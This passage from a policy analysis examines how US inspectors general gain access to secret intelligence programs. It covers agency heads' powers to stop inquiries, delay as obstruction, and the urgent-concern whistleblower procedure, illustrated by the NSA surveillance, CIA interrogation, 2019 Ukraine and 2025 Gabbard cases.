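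Fine already had a clearance but needed clearances for his staff. According to The Spokesman-Review, he asked Gonzales for them on 20 October 2006 and, about a month later, learned that the White House had agreed. On 27 November, seven weeks before the program ended, the ACLU (2006) welcomed his decision to open a review of the department's controls and its use of information from the program. The Los Angeles Times' *NSA spy program is under review* noted that Fine was not expected to decide whether the program was constitutional.

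The White House was therefore only partly responsible for the delay after December 2005. Fine at first chose to send the matter elsewhere, and when he did ask for clearances, he got an answer within weeks. Before the newspaper's report, though, his staff could have investigated only if someone with access had told them what was happening.

#### What the delays cost

In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of the five agencies involved to review the whole program. Together they interviewed about 200 people and read the authorizations and legal opinions. Addington, Yoo, former Attorney General John Ashcroft, former CIA director George Tenet and former White House chief of staff Andrew Card declined interviews or did not reply.

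Without accounts from Ashcroft or Yoo, Fine's office could not establish how Yoo came to advise the White House directly, or how hard Ashcroft had pressed to bring in more lawyers. The NSA inspector general asked the White House for records of its meetings about the program but had received no answer by the time he published his review. Paul Wolfowitz, the former Deputy Secretary of Defense, declined to speak to the defense inspector general, who now has the power to subpoena testimony from former officials like him.

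The NSA inspector general could not determine the extent of one incident of improper collection because the agency had deleted all related records in 2004. The CIA had never set up a way to assess how useful the program was, so its inspector general could not reach an independent conclusion. An auditor with access in 2001 could have told managers to keep such records from the start.

The effects extended to criminal trials. Prosecutors must give defendants certain evidence, including evidence that may help the defense. The Justice Department knew by 2002 that material from the program might fall under this duty, but it assigned the question to Yoo in 2003 and gave no terrorism prosecutor access until mid-2004. In 2009 Fine's office recommended that the department consider re-examining past cases. If his staff had gained access earlier, they could have raised the problem while more of those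 cases were open.

It is much less clear that involving the inspectors general earlier would have prevented the legal crisis. The NSA's office had been inside the program for 16 months when Addington turned it away. The decision to let in more Justice Department lawyers exposed the weak legal opinions. Fine's office blamed the tight limits on access for the department's failure to review the program's legality properly in its early years.

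The inspectors general gave the public an unclassified summary in July 2009, but the full report remained secret until April 2015, when the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2015) announced the release of a partly declassified version.

### The CIA's interrogation program

In 2002 the CIA began to hold suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and to use harsh interrogation methods on some of them. That November, about three months after the first waterboarding, the head of the agency's clandestine service told the inspector general, John Helgerson, about the program. In January 2003 the same official reported that staff might have used unauthorized methods on a prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, and asked Helgerson's office to investigate. The office opened a wider review that month.

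The CIA inspector general's office interviewed more than 100 people, read over 38,000 pages of documents and visited interrogation sites. Its staff examined 92 videotapes of interrogations, 90 showing the prisoner Abu Zubaydah and two showing al-Nashiri. They counted 83 waterboard applications on Abu Zubaydah. When they compared the tapes with written logs and cables, they found that 21 hours were missing from the recordings, including two waterboarding sessions. Eleven tapes were blank. CIA officials destroyed the tapes in November 2005, so the inspector general's account is now one of the main records of what they contained.

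In a classified report of 7 May 2004, Helgerson found that interrogators had used far more water than the Justice Department's legal opinion described. Staff had also threatened a prisoner with a handgun and a power drill without authorization. Helgerson concluded that the program had produced useful intelligence but found it hard to say whether the harsh methods were responsible. His review gave Justice Department lawyers a detailed factual record to compare with the conduct they had approved. The NSA's inspector general knew what his agency was doing but could not see the legal opinions.

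Tenet, who was still CIA director, suspended the harsh methods in June 2004. The timing suggests the report contributed, though he was also responding to new doubts at the Justice Department, where Goldsmith was reviewing the legal advice. But the department approved the methods again in new opinions in 2005, and in 2007 Hayden, by then CIA director, ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's own office. When the government released a fuller version of the report in August 2009, Attorney General Eric Holder asked a prosecutor to examine the interrogations. The prosecutor closed the last cases in 2012 without charges.

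Helgerson's office had a statutory basis, which Brenner's lacked, but Helgerson also had the help of a senior manager who came forward. If the head of the clandestine service had not told him about the program, he might have learned of it from a worried employee, or much later from the press.

### Whether "all records" means all records

Another law may protect some of a program's records even when an inspector general has full access to the program. Separate statutes and court rules restrict who may see grand jury testimony, wiretap material and credit reports. For years the Justice Department gave its inspector general these records when he asked for them. In 2010 FBI lawyers began to object, arguing that the 1978 Act's provision for access to "all records" did not override those restrictions.

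In July 2015 the Office of Legal Counsel largely agreed, concluding that the department could share these records with the inspector general for many of his reviews, but not all of them. The office reasoned that Congress had protected the records in specific terms and had not clearly exempted inspectors general. Michael Horowitz, who had succeeded Fine, objected that the opinion let the department decide what its own auditor could see. The legal argument was respectable, since courts often prefer a specific rule to a general one, but the opinion was bad for oversight because a manager could delay any sensitive inquiry by asking lawyers to check each file.

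Congress settled most of the dispute in the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016. The access clause now applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless Congress has passed a law that expressly mentions the inspector general and limits the office's access. An agency can therefore no longer cite a general secrecy statute to withhold records. Under separate rules, most inspectors general must request grand jury material through the Attorney General.

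The 2016 Act amended the Inspector General Act of 1978, so it covers the inspectors general of the Defense Department and the NSA, but not those of the CIA and the intelligence community (IC IG), who have their own statutes. In the 2021 edition of the U.S. Code, the IC IG's access clause has no similar wording about other laws, so an agency could still try the FBI's argument against him. The exception in the 2016 Act preserves the Secretary of Defense's power to stop certain inquiries, because the law granting that power names the inspector general.

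All of these offices still have trouble getting records that belong to someone else. Section 406 covers material "available to" the inspector general's own agency. The NSA did not have copies of Yoo's opinions in 2003, so its inspector general would struggle to claim them under that clause even today. The defense inspector general had a better case for the fuller version of the messages in the Signal inquiry, because the department held a copy and the clause doesn't require it to have created the record. But he could not subpoena his own department, and he finished the report without the fuller version.

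## When an agency head may stop an inquiry

Three defense and intelligence officials can stop an inspector general's inquiry on national-security grounds: the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the CIA. The official must explain each decision to Congress in writing, but Congress does not vote on it.

Agency heads seem to use their power to stop an inquiry very rarely. GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) surveyed seven inspector general offices and found a single use, by the Attorney General in 1998. Inspectors general complain much more often about delays and missing records, which an official can cause without sending Congress an explanation.

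### The three powers

The defense power is the oldest. Congress created it in 1982, along with the department's statutory inspector general. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, the Secretary has "authority, direction, and control" over any audit, investigation or subpoena that requires access to information in five categories:

- sensitive operational plans
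- intelligence matters
- counterintelligence matters
- criminal investigations by other parts of the department that relate to national security
- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

The last category is broad enough to cover most secret programs. The Secretary may prohibit the work if he determines that doing so is necessary to preserve the country's national security interests.

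The Secretary can also let an audit continue but deny the auditors access to particular information. Congress added this option in 2016, in the same act that strengthened inspectors general's right to access records. The option does not appear in the version of the law in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010).

The U.S. Code gives the DNI a simpler power, with no list of categories, to stop any inquiry by the IC IG if this is necessary to protect "vital" national security interests. The CIA Director has nearly the same power over the CIA's inspector general under section 3517 of title 50. "Vital" sounds stricter than the Secretary's test, but each official decides alone whether the facts meet the standard, and none of the three provisions assigns anyone else to review that decision.

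| | Secretary of Defense | DNI | CIA Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | 5 U.S.C. 408(b) | 50 U.S.C. 3033(f) | 50 U.S.C. 3517(b) |
| Grounds | Necessary to preserve national security interests, where the work needs information in one of five categories | Necessary to protect vital national security interests | Necessary to protect vital national security interests |
| What the official can stop | Audits, investigations, subpoenas and access to the listed information | Investigations, inspections, audits and reviews | Audits, inspections, investigations and subpoenas |
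| First notice to Congress | From the inspector general, within 30 days | From the DNI, with reasons, within 7 days | From the Director, with reasons, within 7 days |
| Second notice | From the Secretary, with reasons, within 30 days of the first | None required | None required |
| Who receives it | Both armed services committees, Senate Homeland Security, House Oversight and other appropriate committees | Both intelligence committees | Both intelligence committees |
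| Inspector general's say | Writes the first notice | May comment on the DNI's reasons | May comment on the Director's reasons |

The defense provision was current on 23 September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Inspector General*. Congress reworded the provision's list of committees in December 2022, but the Code still shows the older list, with the change in a note. Both versions name the two armed services committees.

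The Secretary of Defense can do more than prohibit an inquiry. For example, he could order the inspector general to narrow an audit of intelligence matters, though he would have to explain that to Congress, as he would a prohibition. The Director of National Intelligence has only "general supervision" of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community.

Fox, then a senior adviser to the DNI, explained how he understood that phrase in his 2025 written answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. He wrote that the DNI cannot order the inspector general to open or complete a particular inquiry, or dictate its outcome, and that no senior official except the DNI can prohibit an inquiry.

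Fox accepted that the DNI can also block the issuing of a report. Section 3033(f) does not mention reports, but an official who can forbid auditors to complete their work can presumably hold back the final document. On this reading, the DNI could wait for an inquiry's findings before deciding whether to stop it.

The defense and CIA provisions apply only after the inspector general has decided to conduct an inquiry. This suggests that neither the Secretary of Defense nor the CIA director can declare a whole subject off limits in advance. The DNI's provision lacks this condition, so a DNI might claim the power to do so.

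### An audit stopped on day ten

Suppose a secret weapons program uses both defense and intelligence money, and a tip suggests that its managers have falsified test results. The IC IG and the defense inspector general open separate audits. To halt all the work, the DNI must stop the IC IG's audit and the Secretary of Defense must stop the defense inspector general's, because neither official controls the other's inspector general.

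| Day | The IC IG's audit | The defense inspector general's audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audit opens | Audit opens |
| 10 | DNI prohibits it | Secretary prohibits it |
| 17 | Last day for the DNI to send reasons to the intelligence committees | No notice due yet |
| 40 | No further notice due | Last day for the inspector general to notify the committees |
| 70 | No further notice due | Last day for the Secretary to send reasons, if the first notice went out on day 40 |
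| 71 | Still stopped, unless the DNI has relented | Still stopped, unless the Secretary has relented |

The intelligence committees learn of the order much sooner, but they hear the DNI's account first. The DNI must tell the IC IG when the statement goes to Congress and give him a copy, but can leave details out of the copy to protect intelligence sources and methods. The IC IG may then send comments on the DNI's reasons, though he might not have seen them in full. He has no deadline for doing so.

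At the Defense Department, the inspector general writes to Congress first and can speed up the process by writing early. If he notifies Congress on day 11, the Secretary must give reasons by day 41. The inspector general's statement could also describe what the auditors had found in their first nine days, as long as he followed the rules for classified information. But he has no specific right to answer the Secretary's reasons.

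PolicyRisk's *Special Provisions Concerning the Department of Homeland Security* describes another version of the rule, which applies to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The Secretary must give the inspector general written reasons within seven days. The inspector general then has 30 days to send them to Congress and say whether he agrees. In the weapons example, Congress would have the Secretary's reasons and the inspector general's response by day 47. This seems better than either of the other arrangements, because the inspector general can read the reasons before responding and Congress receives both together.

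Neither the DNI's order nor the Secretary's has an expiry date. The committees could question the official in a closed hearing or try to cut the program's budget, but they could not restart either audit by their own vote. The auditors might know by day ten that some test results were false but never learn who had falsified them.

### Recorded uses

The 1998 case involved a report by the Justice Department's inspector general on allegations that linked the CIA, the Nicaraguan Contra rebels and crack cocaine. On 23 January the Attorney General ordered him to defer its release because it contained information about an ongoing drug investigation. The inspector general notified Congress the same day. The Attorney General lifted the order on 14 July, after the drug investigation had ended, and the inspector general published the report unchanged eight days later.

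This was a limited use of the power because it delayed a finished report for six months but did not prevent the inspector general from gathering evidence or reaching conclusions.

The inspector general offices at the other six agencies in GAO's survey (Defense, the CIA, Treasury, Homeland Security, the Postal Service and the Federal Reserve) reported no uses of the power to stop an inquiry. By May 2009, the Defense Secretary's power had therefore gone unused for 27 years and the CIA Director's for about 20.

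The public record since 2009 contains no report of a Secretary of Defense, a CIA Director or a DNI using the power to stop an inquiry. The IC IG's office did not exist when GAO did its survey, and no comparable survey appears to have followed. The lack of public reports is weak evidence that the DNI and the CIA Director have not used the power, since their statements may be classified and go only to the intelligence committees. A defense prohibition would probably be harder to keep quiet, because the inspector general writes one of the notices and at least four committees receive it.

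### Delay and non-cooperation

In 2010, a year after GAO's survey, senators wrote to each agency whose inspector general had reported problems with cooperation, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Watchdog interference* (2010). Senator Chuck Grassley complained of "delays, red tape, and roadblocks". The White House budget office replied that it expected all agencies to cooperate with oversight.

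An official could obstruct the audits in the weapons example without a formal order. On day ten, the program's security office might tell the auditors that it could not give them access because their forms were incomplete. Since no one would have prohibited the audits, no one would owe Congress a statement on day 17, 40 or 70. The forms might really be incomplete, so each inspector general would have to decide when slow paperwork had become obstruction. An accusation could damage his relations with people whose help he needed.

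Delay has advantages over prohibition for an official who wants an inquiry to fail. The agency head must defend a prohibition to Congress, and the inspector general can dispute the reasons given. A mid-level manager can delay an inquiry and blame the workload. Witnesses may leave the government while the auditors wait, and records may disappear, as some of the NSA's surveillance records did in 2004.

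An agency can also refuse records on grounds unrelated to national security, as the Defense Department did with Hegseth's messages in the Signal inquiry. Section 408(b) does not require the Secretary to explain that kind of refusal to Congress.

Critics have argued that an agency head's formal power to stop an inquiry should be the only way to keep sensitive records from an inspector general. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Light (2015) examined the history of the Justice Department's provision and found no power to limit access to sensitive information beyond a prohibition that the Attorney General must report to the inspector general and Congress. Brian, in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on All Means All*, also stressed that the Attorney General must justify a prohibition in writing. The FBI's lawyers avoided that step by relying on other secrecy laws when they objected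 to handing over records.

#### The dispute at Homeland Security

The threat of a formal prohibition can also put pressure on an inspector general. In early 2026 DHS asked its inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, for a list of all his ongoing investigations. Senator Tammy Duckworth accused the department of making "repeated tacit threats" to use the prohibition power, which she said no DHS Secretary had ever used. The department's general counsel, James Percival, replied that Secretary Kristi Noem had not tried to stop any investigation. He had requested the list so she could judge whether using the power might ever be appropriate, according to *Democrat senator rages when Noem dares to enforce the law* (2026), a report by the conservative outlet The Blaze.

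Percival had a point, since a Secretary can't decide whether to stop an inquiry she doesn't know about. But she may stop only work that requires certain kinds of sensitive information, and a list of every investigation would also include ordinary misconduct cases and perhaps cases about her own staff.

By March, Cuffari was alleging that the department had "systematically obstructed" his work. Grassley said he had heard that a department memo barred Cuffari from discussing with certain committees a classified report on covert tests of airport checkpoints. CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report* says Percival had also warned Cuffari that notifying Congress about access problems could amount to "bad faith". Such a warning can discourage an inspector general from reporting an agency's obstruction.

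President Trump fired Noem that month, but the effects lasted longer. In August the inspector general reported that a policy from her time had hampered an inquiry into disaster-relief employees who skipped homes with Trump signs (Newhouse, 2026, *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes*). The administration had little obvious reason to protect those employees, so the policy may have obstructed an inquiry that the department's leaders would have wanted to succeed.

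#### How long an inspector general might wait

Fox told the senators that he would respond to an attempt to stop an audit much as he would to a refusal of access, by working his way up to the DNI or the agency head. He would report the dispute to Congress only after deciding that he could not resolve it, at which point the law requires a report.

This is a sensible way to clear up a misunderstanding, but none of the steps has a deadline. An official who kept negotiating could delay the report to Congress for months, while a DNI who formally prohibited the inquiry would have to explain why within a week.

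### The argument for the power

The argument for these powers is that the President is responsible for national-security information and agency heads protect it on his behalf, so an auditor they supervise should not be able to overrule them. When Duckworth objected to the DHS power, a department spokeswoman defended it on democratic grounds, answering that Congress had passed the law and could change it.

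This premise is weak because an inspector general also belongs to the executive branch. The President appoints most of those who examine intelligence programs and can remove them, so showing them a file does not take it out of his control. The premise also doesn't explain why Congress gave the power to stop an inquiry to the official whose programs are under review. Congress could have required the President's personal approval, which would be a small burden because officials almost never use the power. However, that requirement would not have helped in 2006, when President Bush himself blocked the security clearances for a Justice Department inquiry into his surveillance program.

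The second premise is that some inquiries could expose operations. Auditors might need to interview an undercover officer or subpoena a company with secret ties to an agency. Each additional person with access also increases the risk of a leak. The CIA's *Briefing Book for the DDCI* includes a related warning from Lawrence Houston, a former general counsel of the agency. He argued that a CIA inspector general who reported to anyone other than the Director would lose the candor of his relationship with the Director and the ability to keep his files confidential.

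These risks are real, but they usually justify only measures short of ending an inquiry. An agency could postpone a dangerous interview, limit the number of auditors or delay publication, as the Attorney General did in 1998. None of the three provisions requires an official to try such measures first. Inspectors general have also handled very sensitive material. The CIA's office, for example, visited secret interrogation sites and watched the tapes. The law requires the IC IG to give due regard to protecting sources and methods when preparing a report.

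The third premise is that notice to Congress prevents abuse. It has some support, because there is no recorded use of the power to stop an inquiry at Defense or the CIA before 2009. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info* considered the defense inspector general well placed to oversee secret programs, even though the Secretary can use this power and justify it to Congress afterwards.

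But one would expect the same record if officials had found easier ways to obstruct an inquiry. Congress also receives notice only after the work has stopped, and the official who stopped it writes the explanation. In an intelligence case, the members who read that explanation may be unable to discuss it in public.

Having to notify Congress probably discourages open prohibitions, since few agency heads would want to explain a prohibition to a hostile committee. It does not discourage delay, which requires no notice. Congress could address part of this problem by treating a long delay as a prohibition. For example, if an agency had not granted access within 30 days, its head would have to send Congress the statement of reasons required for a prohibition.

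## Reporting to Congress and the urgent-concern procedure

The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community sends most reports to Congress through the Director of National Intelligence, who can add comments. The Inspector General writes directly to the intelligence committees in only a few situations, such as when unable to resolve a dispute with the Director.

Intelligence employees can use the "urgent concern" procedure to take a serious complaint to Congress, but they depend on the office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to either forward the complaint or explain how to deliver it securely. In 2019 the acting DNI held back a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president for about three weeks longer than the procedure normally allows. In May 2025 a whistleblower filed a complaint about DNI Tulsi Gabbard, and the senior leaders of Congress first saw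 it in February 2026.

### Regular and immediate reports

The U.S. Code requires the IC IG to certify his access to information in a semiannual report. The report must also list each audit, inspection, investigation and review from the six months it covers, describe the significant problems he found, and state whether agencies have carried out his earlier recommendations. Other reports are required only when certain events occur.

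| Report | When the IC IG sends it | How it reaches Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Semiannual report | By 31 October and 30 April | The DNI forwards it within 30 days |
| Particularly serious or flagrant problem | Immediately | The DNI forwards it within 7 days |
| Inquiry that a leader of an intelligence committee requested | No set date | The DNI submits it, with no deadline |
| Unresolved dispute, or inquiry into a senior official | Immediately | The IC IG sends it himself |

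All of these go to the House and Senate intelligence committees. When part of a semiannual or immediate report concerns an agency inside a larger department, the committees that oversee the department also receive that part. The armed services committees, for example, would receive a passage about the NSA.

The IC IG must notify the intelligence committees himself in five situations, which the Legal Information Institute's *50 U.S. Code § 3033* sets out in full:

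- He has a dispute with the DNI that affects his work and that he can't resolve.
- An inquiry focuses on a current or former senior intelligence official, such as the head of an agency.
- He has to report a possible crime by one of those officials to the Justice Department.
- The Justice Department tells him whether it will prosecute one of them.
- He can't get important documents after trying every alternative.

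An inquiry into the DNI would therefore reach the committees without going through the DNI. The CIA's inspector general works under similar rules. An older text of his statute, OpenJurist's *50 USC 403q*, requires him to report flagrant problems to the CIA Director, who must send the report to the intelligence committees within seven days.

The public mostly sees totals and short summaries, because the semiannual report is classified, with an unclassified version "as appropriate", and the law does not require a public version of the immediate reports.

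### How an urgent concern reaches Congress

Congress created the urgent-concern procedure in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. An employee who discloses classified information to an unauthorized person can lose their career or face prosecution, so the act gave employees a lawful way to report to the intelligence committees.

The IC IG's statute now recognizes three kinds of urgent concern. The first is a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. It must be a matter of national security and more than a disagreement about policy. The second is a false statement to Congress about an important fact, or the deliberate withholding of such a fact from Congress. The third is a reprisal against someone for reporting an urgent concern.

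The procedure has four steps.

1. An employee or contractor submits a written complaint to the inspector general. Former employees can do so too, about events during their employment. If someone can't put the complaint in writing, the inspector general's staff must write it down for them.

2. The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint "appears credible". Since December 2024 the 14 days have run from the date on which the employee confirms that they intend to report to Congress. Before that, they ran from the date the complaint arrived. A public guide, ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*, gives the older rule, so an employee who relied on it might not know that they have to confirm anything. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.)

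3. The inspector general sends the complaint and his decision to the DNI, who has seven calendar days to forward them to the intelligence committees with any comments.

4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may contact the committees directly. The employee must first give the DNI notice through the inspector general, and then obtain and follow the DNI's directions on how to protect classified information. The DNI has no deadline for giving those directions.

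The inspector general must tell the employee about each action within three days. The employee may also tell committee members or staff that a complaint exists and when it was filed. Courts can't review what the inspector general or the DNI does at any step.

Employees of the NSA, DIA, NGA and NRO can choose between the IC IG and the defense inspector general. The defense route, set out in PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, follows the same steps, with the agency's head in the DNI's place. On this route, an agency head who decides that he has a conflict of interest must return the complaint to the inspector general, who then sends it to the DNI and the Secretary of Defense. This helps when a complaint concerns the director of the NSA, provided the director admits the conflict, but not when it concerns the DNI.

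### The 2019 complaint about Ukraine

In 2019, an intelligence employee filed a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The employee had not heard the call, but White House officials had told them that Trump pressed Zelensky to help his re-election campaign by investigating former Vice President Joe Biden and his son Hunter. The IC IG at the time, Michael Atkinson, judged the complaint urgent and credible on the last of the 14 days he had to review it.

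| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Trump speaks to Zelensky |
| 12 August | The employee files the complaint |
| 26 August | Atkinson sends it to the acting DNI, Joseph Maguire |
| 2 September | The usual seven days for forwarding end |
| 3 September | The Justice Department advises that Maguire need not forward it |
| 9 September | Atkinson tells the House committee that the complaint exists |
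| 17 September | Atkinson writes to the committee again |
| 19 September | Atkinson testifies in a closed hearing |
| 24 September | The complainant gives notice of a plan to contact the committees directly |
| 26 September | Maguire testifies in public, with the complaint now declassified |

Congress learned of the complaint when Atkinson wrote to the leaders of the House committee that he had received it on 12 August (Intelligence Community Inspector General, 2019). In a second letter, he reported that he had been trying to get direction from Maguire. The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, published both letters on 19 September (PBS, *Read what the inspector general said about the urgent whistleblower concern*, 2019).

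#### The legal dispute

Atkinson argued that the complaint concerned an intelligence activity because the DNI leads the intelligence agencies' work against foreign interference in elections. A 2018 executive order also required the DNI to report on such interference within 45 days of a federal election. Atkinson thought the President might have asked for an illegal foreign campaign contribution. He added that an official who sought foreign help in an election could create serious counterintelligence risks.

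The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed. At that time the law covered only problems with an intelligence activity "within the responsibility and authority" of the DNI. In *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), the office's head, Steven Engel, reasoned that the President does not belong to the intelligence community and that a diplomatic call is not an intelligence operation. He pointed out that the same body of law elsewhere uses "intelligence activities" to mean the work of intelligence agencies.

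Engel also argued that Atkinson, as inspector general, could examine how well the DNI countered election interference but could not investigate the interference himself. Engel compared this with a case in which a federal appeals court ruled that the Transportation Department's inspector general had exceeded his authority by joining a routine agency investigation. Engel concluded that because the complaint was not an urgent concern, the DNI had no duty to forward it within seven days. The complaint went to the Justice Department's Criminal Division instead.

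Dozens of other inspectors general backed Atkinson. In a joint letter, they called Engel's opinion "wrong as a matter of law and policy" and asked him to withdraw or change it, as Law & Crime reported. According to Government Executive's *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion* (2019), they warned that the opinion could discourage future whistleblowers. The Office of Legal Counsel (2019) replied on 25 October that the DNI might well have an interest in election security, but that the complainant's information came from White House officials and the press, not from any intelligence operation.

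Engel had the better argument about the definition. If the DNI's interest in election interference made the call an intelligence activity, many other dealings with foreign governments could count as one. Atkinson might have done better to rely on the complaint's separate allegation that White House officials had moved the record of the call to a computer system reserved for highly secret intelligence programs. Misuse of that system would have been closer to the operation of an intelligence activity, but he did not discuss it when explaining why the complaint was urgent.

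The inspectors general had a stronger case on who should decide. The law required the DNI to forward what the inspector general sent him and did not mention a second review. There had not been one in practice either. In CNN's *Acting Intel Chief Testifies About Whistleblower Complaint* (2019), Maguire said that all earlier complaints had gone to the committees whether or not they met the urgent-concern test. He considered this one different because the earlier ones involved people in organizations under the DNI. In another part of the hearing, broadcast by CNN (2019), Representative Eric Swalwell pressed him to admit that he had gone first to White House lawyers about a complaint that concerned the White House. Maguire answered "Yes, but" before Swalwell cut him off.

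The complainant had no clear way to reach Congress without going through Maguire. POGO's *Confrontation over Intelligence Whistleblower Complaint Shows Laws Falling Short* explained that the law allowed a complainant to go directly to Congress when the inspector general failed to pass a complaint on, but here the DNI had stopped it. The complainant's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, gave formal notice anyway, and Schiff (2019) acknowledged it the same day.

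In March 2022, Congress gave inspectors general "sole authority" within the executive branch to determine what is an urgent concern. The Congressional Research Service (2022) lists this change among Congress's efforts to clarify the whistleblower laws. That December, Congress removed the requirements that the reported activity fall under the DNI and involve classified information, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

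Maguire could not withhold the complaint today on the ground that it was not urgent. A future DNI might still object on constitutional grounds, because the Office of Legal Counsel has long doubted that Congress can require officials below the President to hand over classified information. Engel mentioned that doubt in a footnote but did not rely on it. The gap that POGO identified also remains, since the employee has no direct route when the DNI fails to forward a credible complaint.

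#### Atkinson's critics and the 2026 transcripts

Republicans in Congress questioned whether Atkinson should have accepted a second-hand account. In a letter to him, McCarthy, Nunes and Jordan (2019) noted that his office's old complaint form had required first-hand information and that a version dated August 2019 did not. The Federalist's *IC Inspector General Didn't Review Ukraine Call Before Forwarding Whistleblower Complaint* (2019) attacked him for not asking to see the record of the call.

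The objection about first-hand knowledge is weak, because the statute never required it. The other criticism is stronger, because Atkinson knew that a record existed, and asking for it was an obvious step even though he couldn't subpoena the White House. The record turned out to support the main allegation. Colorado Politics' *Whistleblower contacted Democrats before filing Trump complaint that led to first impeachment* (2026) describes the call as centering on Trump's request that Zelensky look into Hunter Biden's business dealings.

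President Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020, but the argument continued. On 24 March 2026 the House Intelligence Committee voted to release transcripts of Atkinson's closed testimony from 19 September and 4 October 2019. Its *Chairman Crawford Releases Transcripts from 2019 Hearings with Former ICIG Michael Atkinson* (2026) announced their publication on 13 April. Gabbard published her own summary that day, along with notes of the interviews Atkinson's staff had conducted.

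The most damaging disclosure is that the complainant had spoken to Democratic staff of the House committee before filing. Atkinson testified that his investigators had asked who else knew about the matter, and that the complainant did not mention the staff. The complainant called Atkinson's office to admit the contact in October 2019, after news reports had revealed it.

The other new details mostly concern how little evidence Atkinson's office had. According to ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), his staff interviewed only four people: the complainant, a colleague and two character references. The colleague told them that he or she would not have reached the complainant's conclusions from the call record alone. Atkinson acknowledged to the committee that he had not investigated whether the alleged events happened. He had also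 asked the inspectors general at State, Justice and Defense whether they could continue if someone stopped him.

Most of what Gabbard presented as evidence of a conspiracy fits the task Congress had given Atkinson. He had two weeks to decide whether a complaint appeared credible, and four interviews are a thin but not absurd basis for that decision. His calls to other inspectors general look like a reasonable precaution, since Maguire could prohibit his inquiry but not theirs.

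The undisclosed contact is a more serious problem because Atkinson needed to know about it when he assessed the complainant's honesty, even though it did not change what the President had said. Atkinson already had reason to look closely, because he had found "some indicia of an arguable political bias" in favor of a rival candidate, as he wrote in his letter to Maguire.

There is also reason to be cautious about Gabbard's selection of quotations, because by then she was herself the subject of an urgent-concern complaint. Crosscheck, a small fact-checking site, concluded in *Do Declassified Memos Challenge Key 2019 Impeachment Testimony?* (2026) that the newly released documents were genuine but concerned peripheral facts. It listed as unresolved whether the Justice Department would act on Gabbard's criminal referral of the complainant.

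### The 2025 complaint about Gabbard

The complaint that the IC IG's office received in May 2025 alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and that a lawyer at an intelligence agency had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) describes the case based on a letter that Fox sent to the intelligence committees on 2 February 2026.

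In early June, Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, decided that the complaint's allegations would amount to an urgent concern if true, but she could not determine whether they were credible. After receiving new evidence, she found in a memo of 9 June that the allegation about the restricted report did not appear credible, and that she still could not assess the one about the unreported crime.

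The whistleblower chose to go to the committees directly and needed the DNI's security directions to do so. The inspector general's office asked ODNI for them at least once a month. When Fox took over in October, ODNI's general counsel told him that the complaint's complex classification had contributed to the delay. Fox raised the matter with Gabbard in December. She said she had not known about it and promised to provide the directions as soon as practicable.

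On 2 February the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that the complaint existed. The "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees) gained access to it the next day, almost eight months after Johnson's second assessment.

Bakaj, who had represented the Ukraine complainant, also represented the complainant in this case. He said on the evening of 3 February that he still had no directions for sharing the complaint with the full committees. He also said officials were raising concerns about executive privilege, the President's claimed right to keep some communications confidential, which suggested to him that the matter involved the White House. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, had read the complaint by then and said both its contents and the delay concerned him.

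ODNI's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Fox called the underlying intelligence report the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent-concern case, and said officials would normally describe such material to the Gang of Eight only in person. But the Gang of Eight saw the complaint one day after a newspaper wrote about it, so classification can't explain why they had to wait until February. If Gabbard really did not know, months of reminders from the inspector general had failed to reach the official whose directions the law required.

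Johnson's doubts about the complaint don't excuse the delay either. Congress created the direct route so that the committees could judge complaints that an inspector general has not found credible. Without a deadline, that decision fell to the office of the person named in the complaint. Johnson or Fox could have treated the silence as an unresolved dispute with the DNI and reported it to the committees, but Bertrand mentions only repeated requests to ODNI.

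### Fourteen days to judge

Urgent-concern complaints are rare. Fox told the House committee in June 2026 that his office had received 52 over the past five fiscal years, or about ten a year. When he took office, he reviewed how these complaints were handled and found "systemic delays and coordination problems". He said that an inspector general who can't get information quickly can't make an informed decision within 14 days.

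His example was a complaint that arrived in January 2026. It stemmed from a private citizen's report to part of ODNI in October 2025, which alleged crimes by someone who worked for another intelligence agency. ODNI staff informed that agency and shared a draft classified memo with its leaders. The draft spread to at least three other government bodies, and someone leaked its contents to the press. The agency's security office then investigated only the ODNI employees who had handled the matter, although its officials later admitted to Fox's team that they knew they had no authority to do this on their own.

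The complaint concerned the agency's conduct, and Fox asked several of the agency's offices, including its inspector general's, for their records. That inspector general's staff replied that they knew of no "responsive documents", although they had begun their own review of the same events eight days earlier. On the fourteenth day, Fox had to decide without being confident that his team had the evidence it needed.

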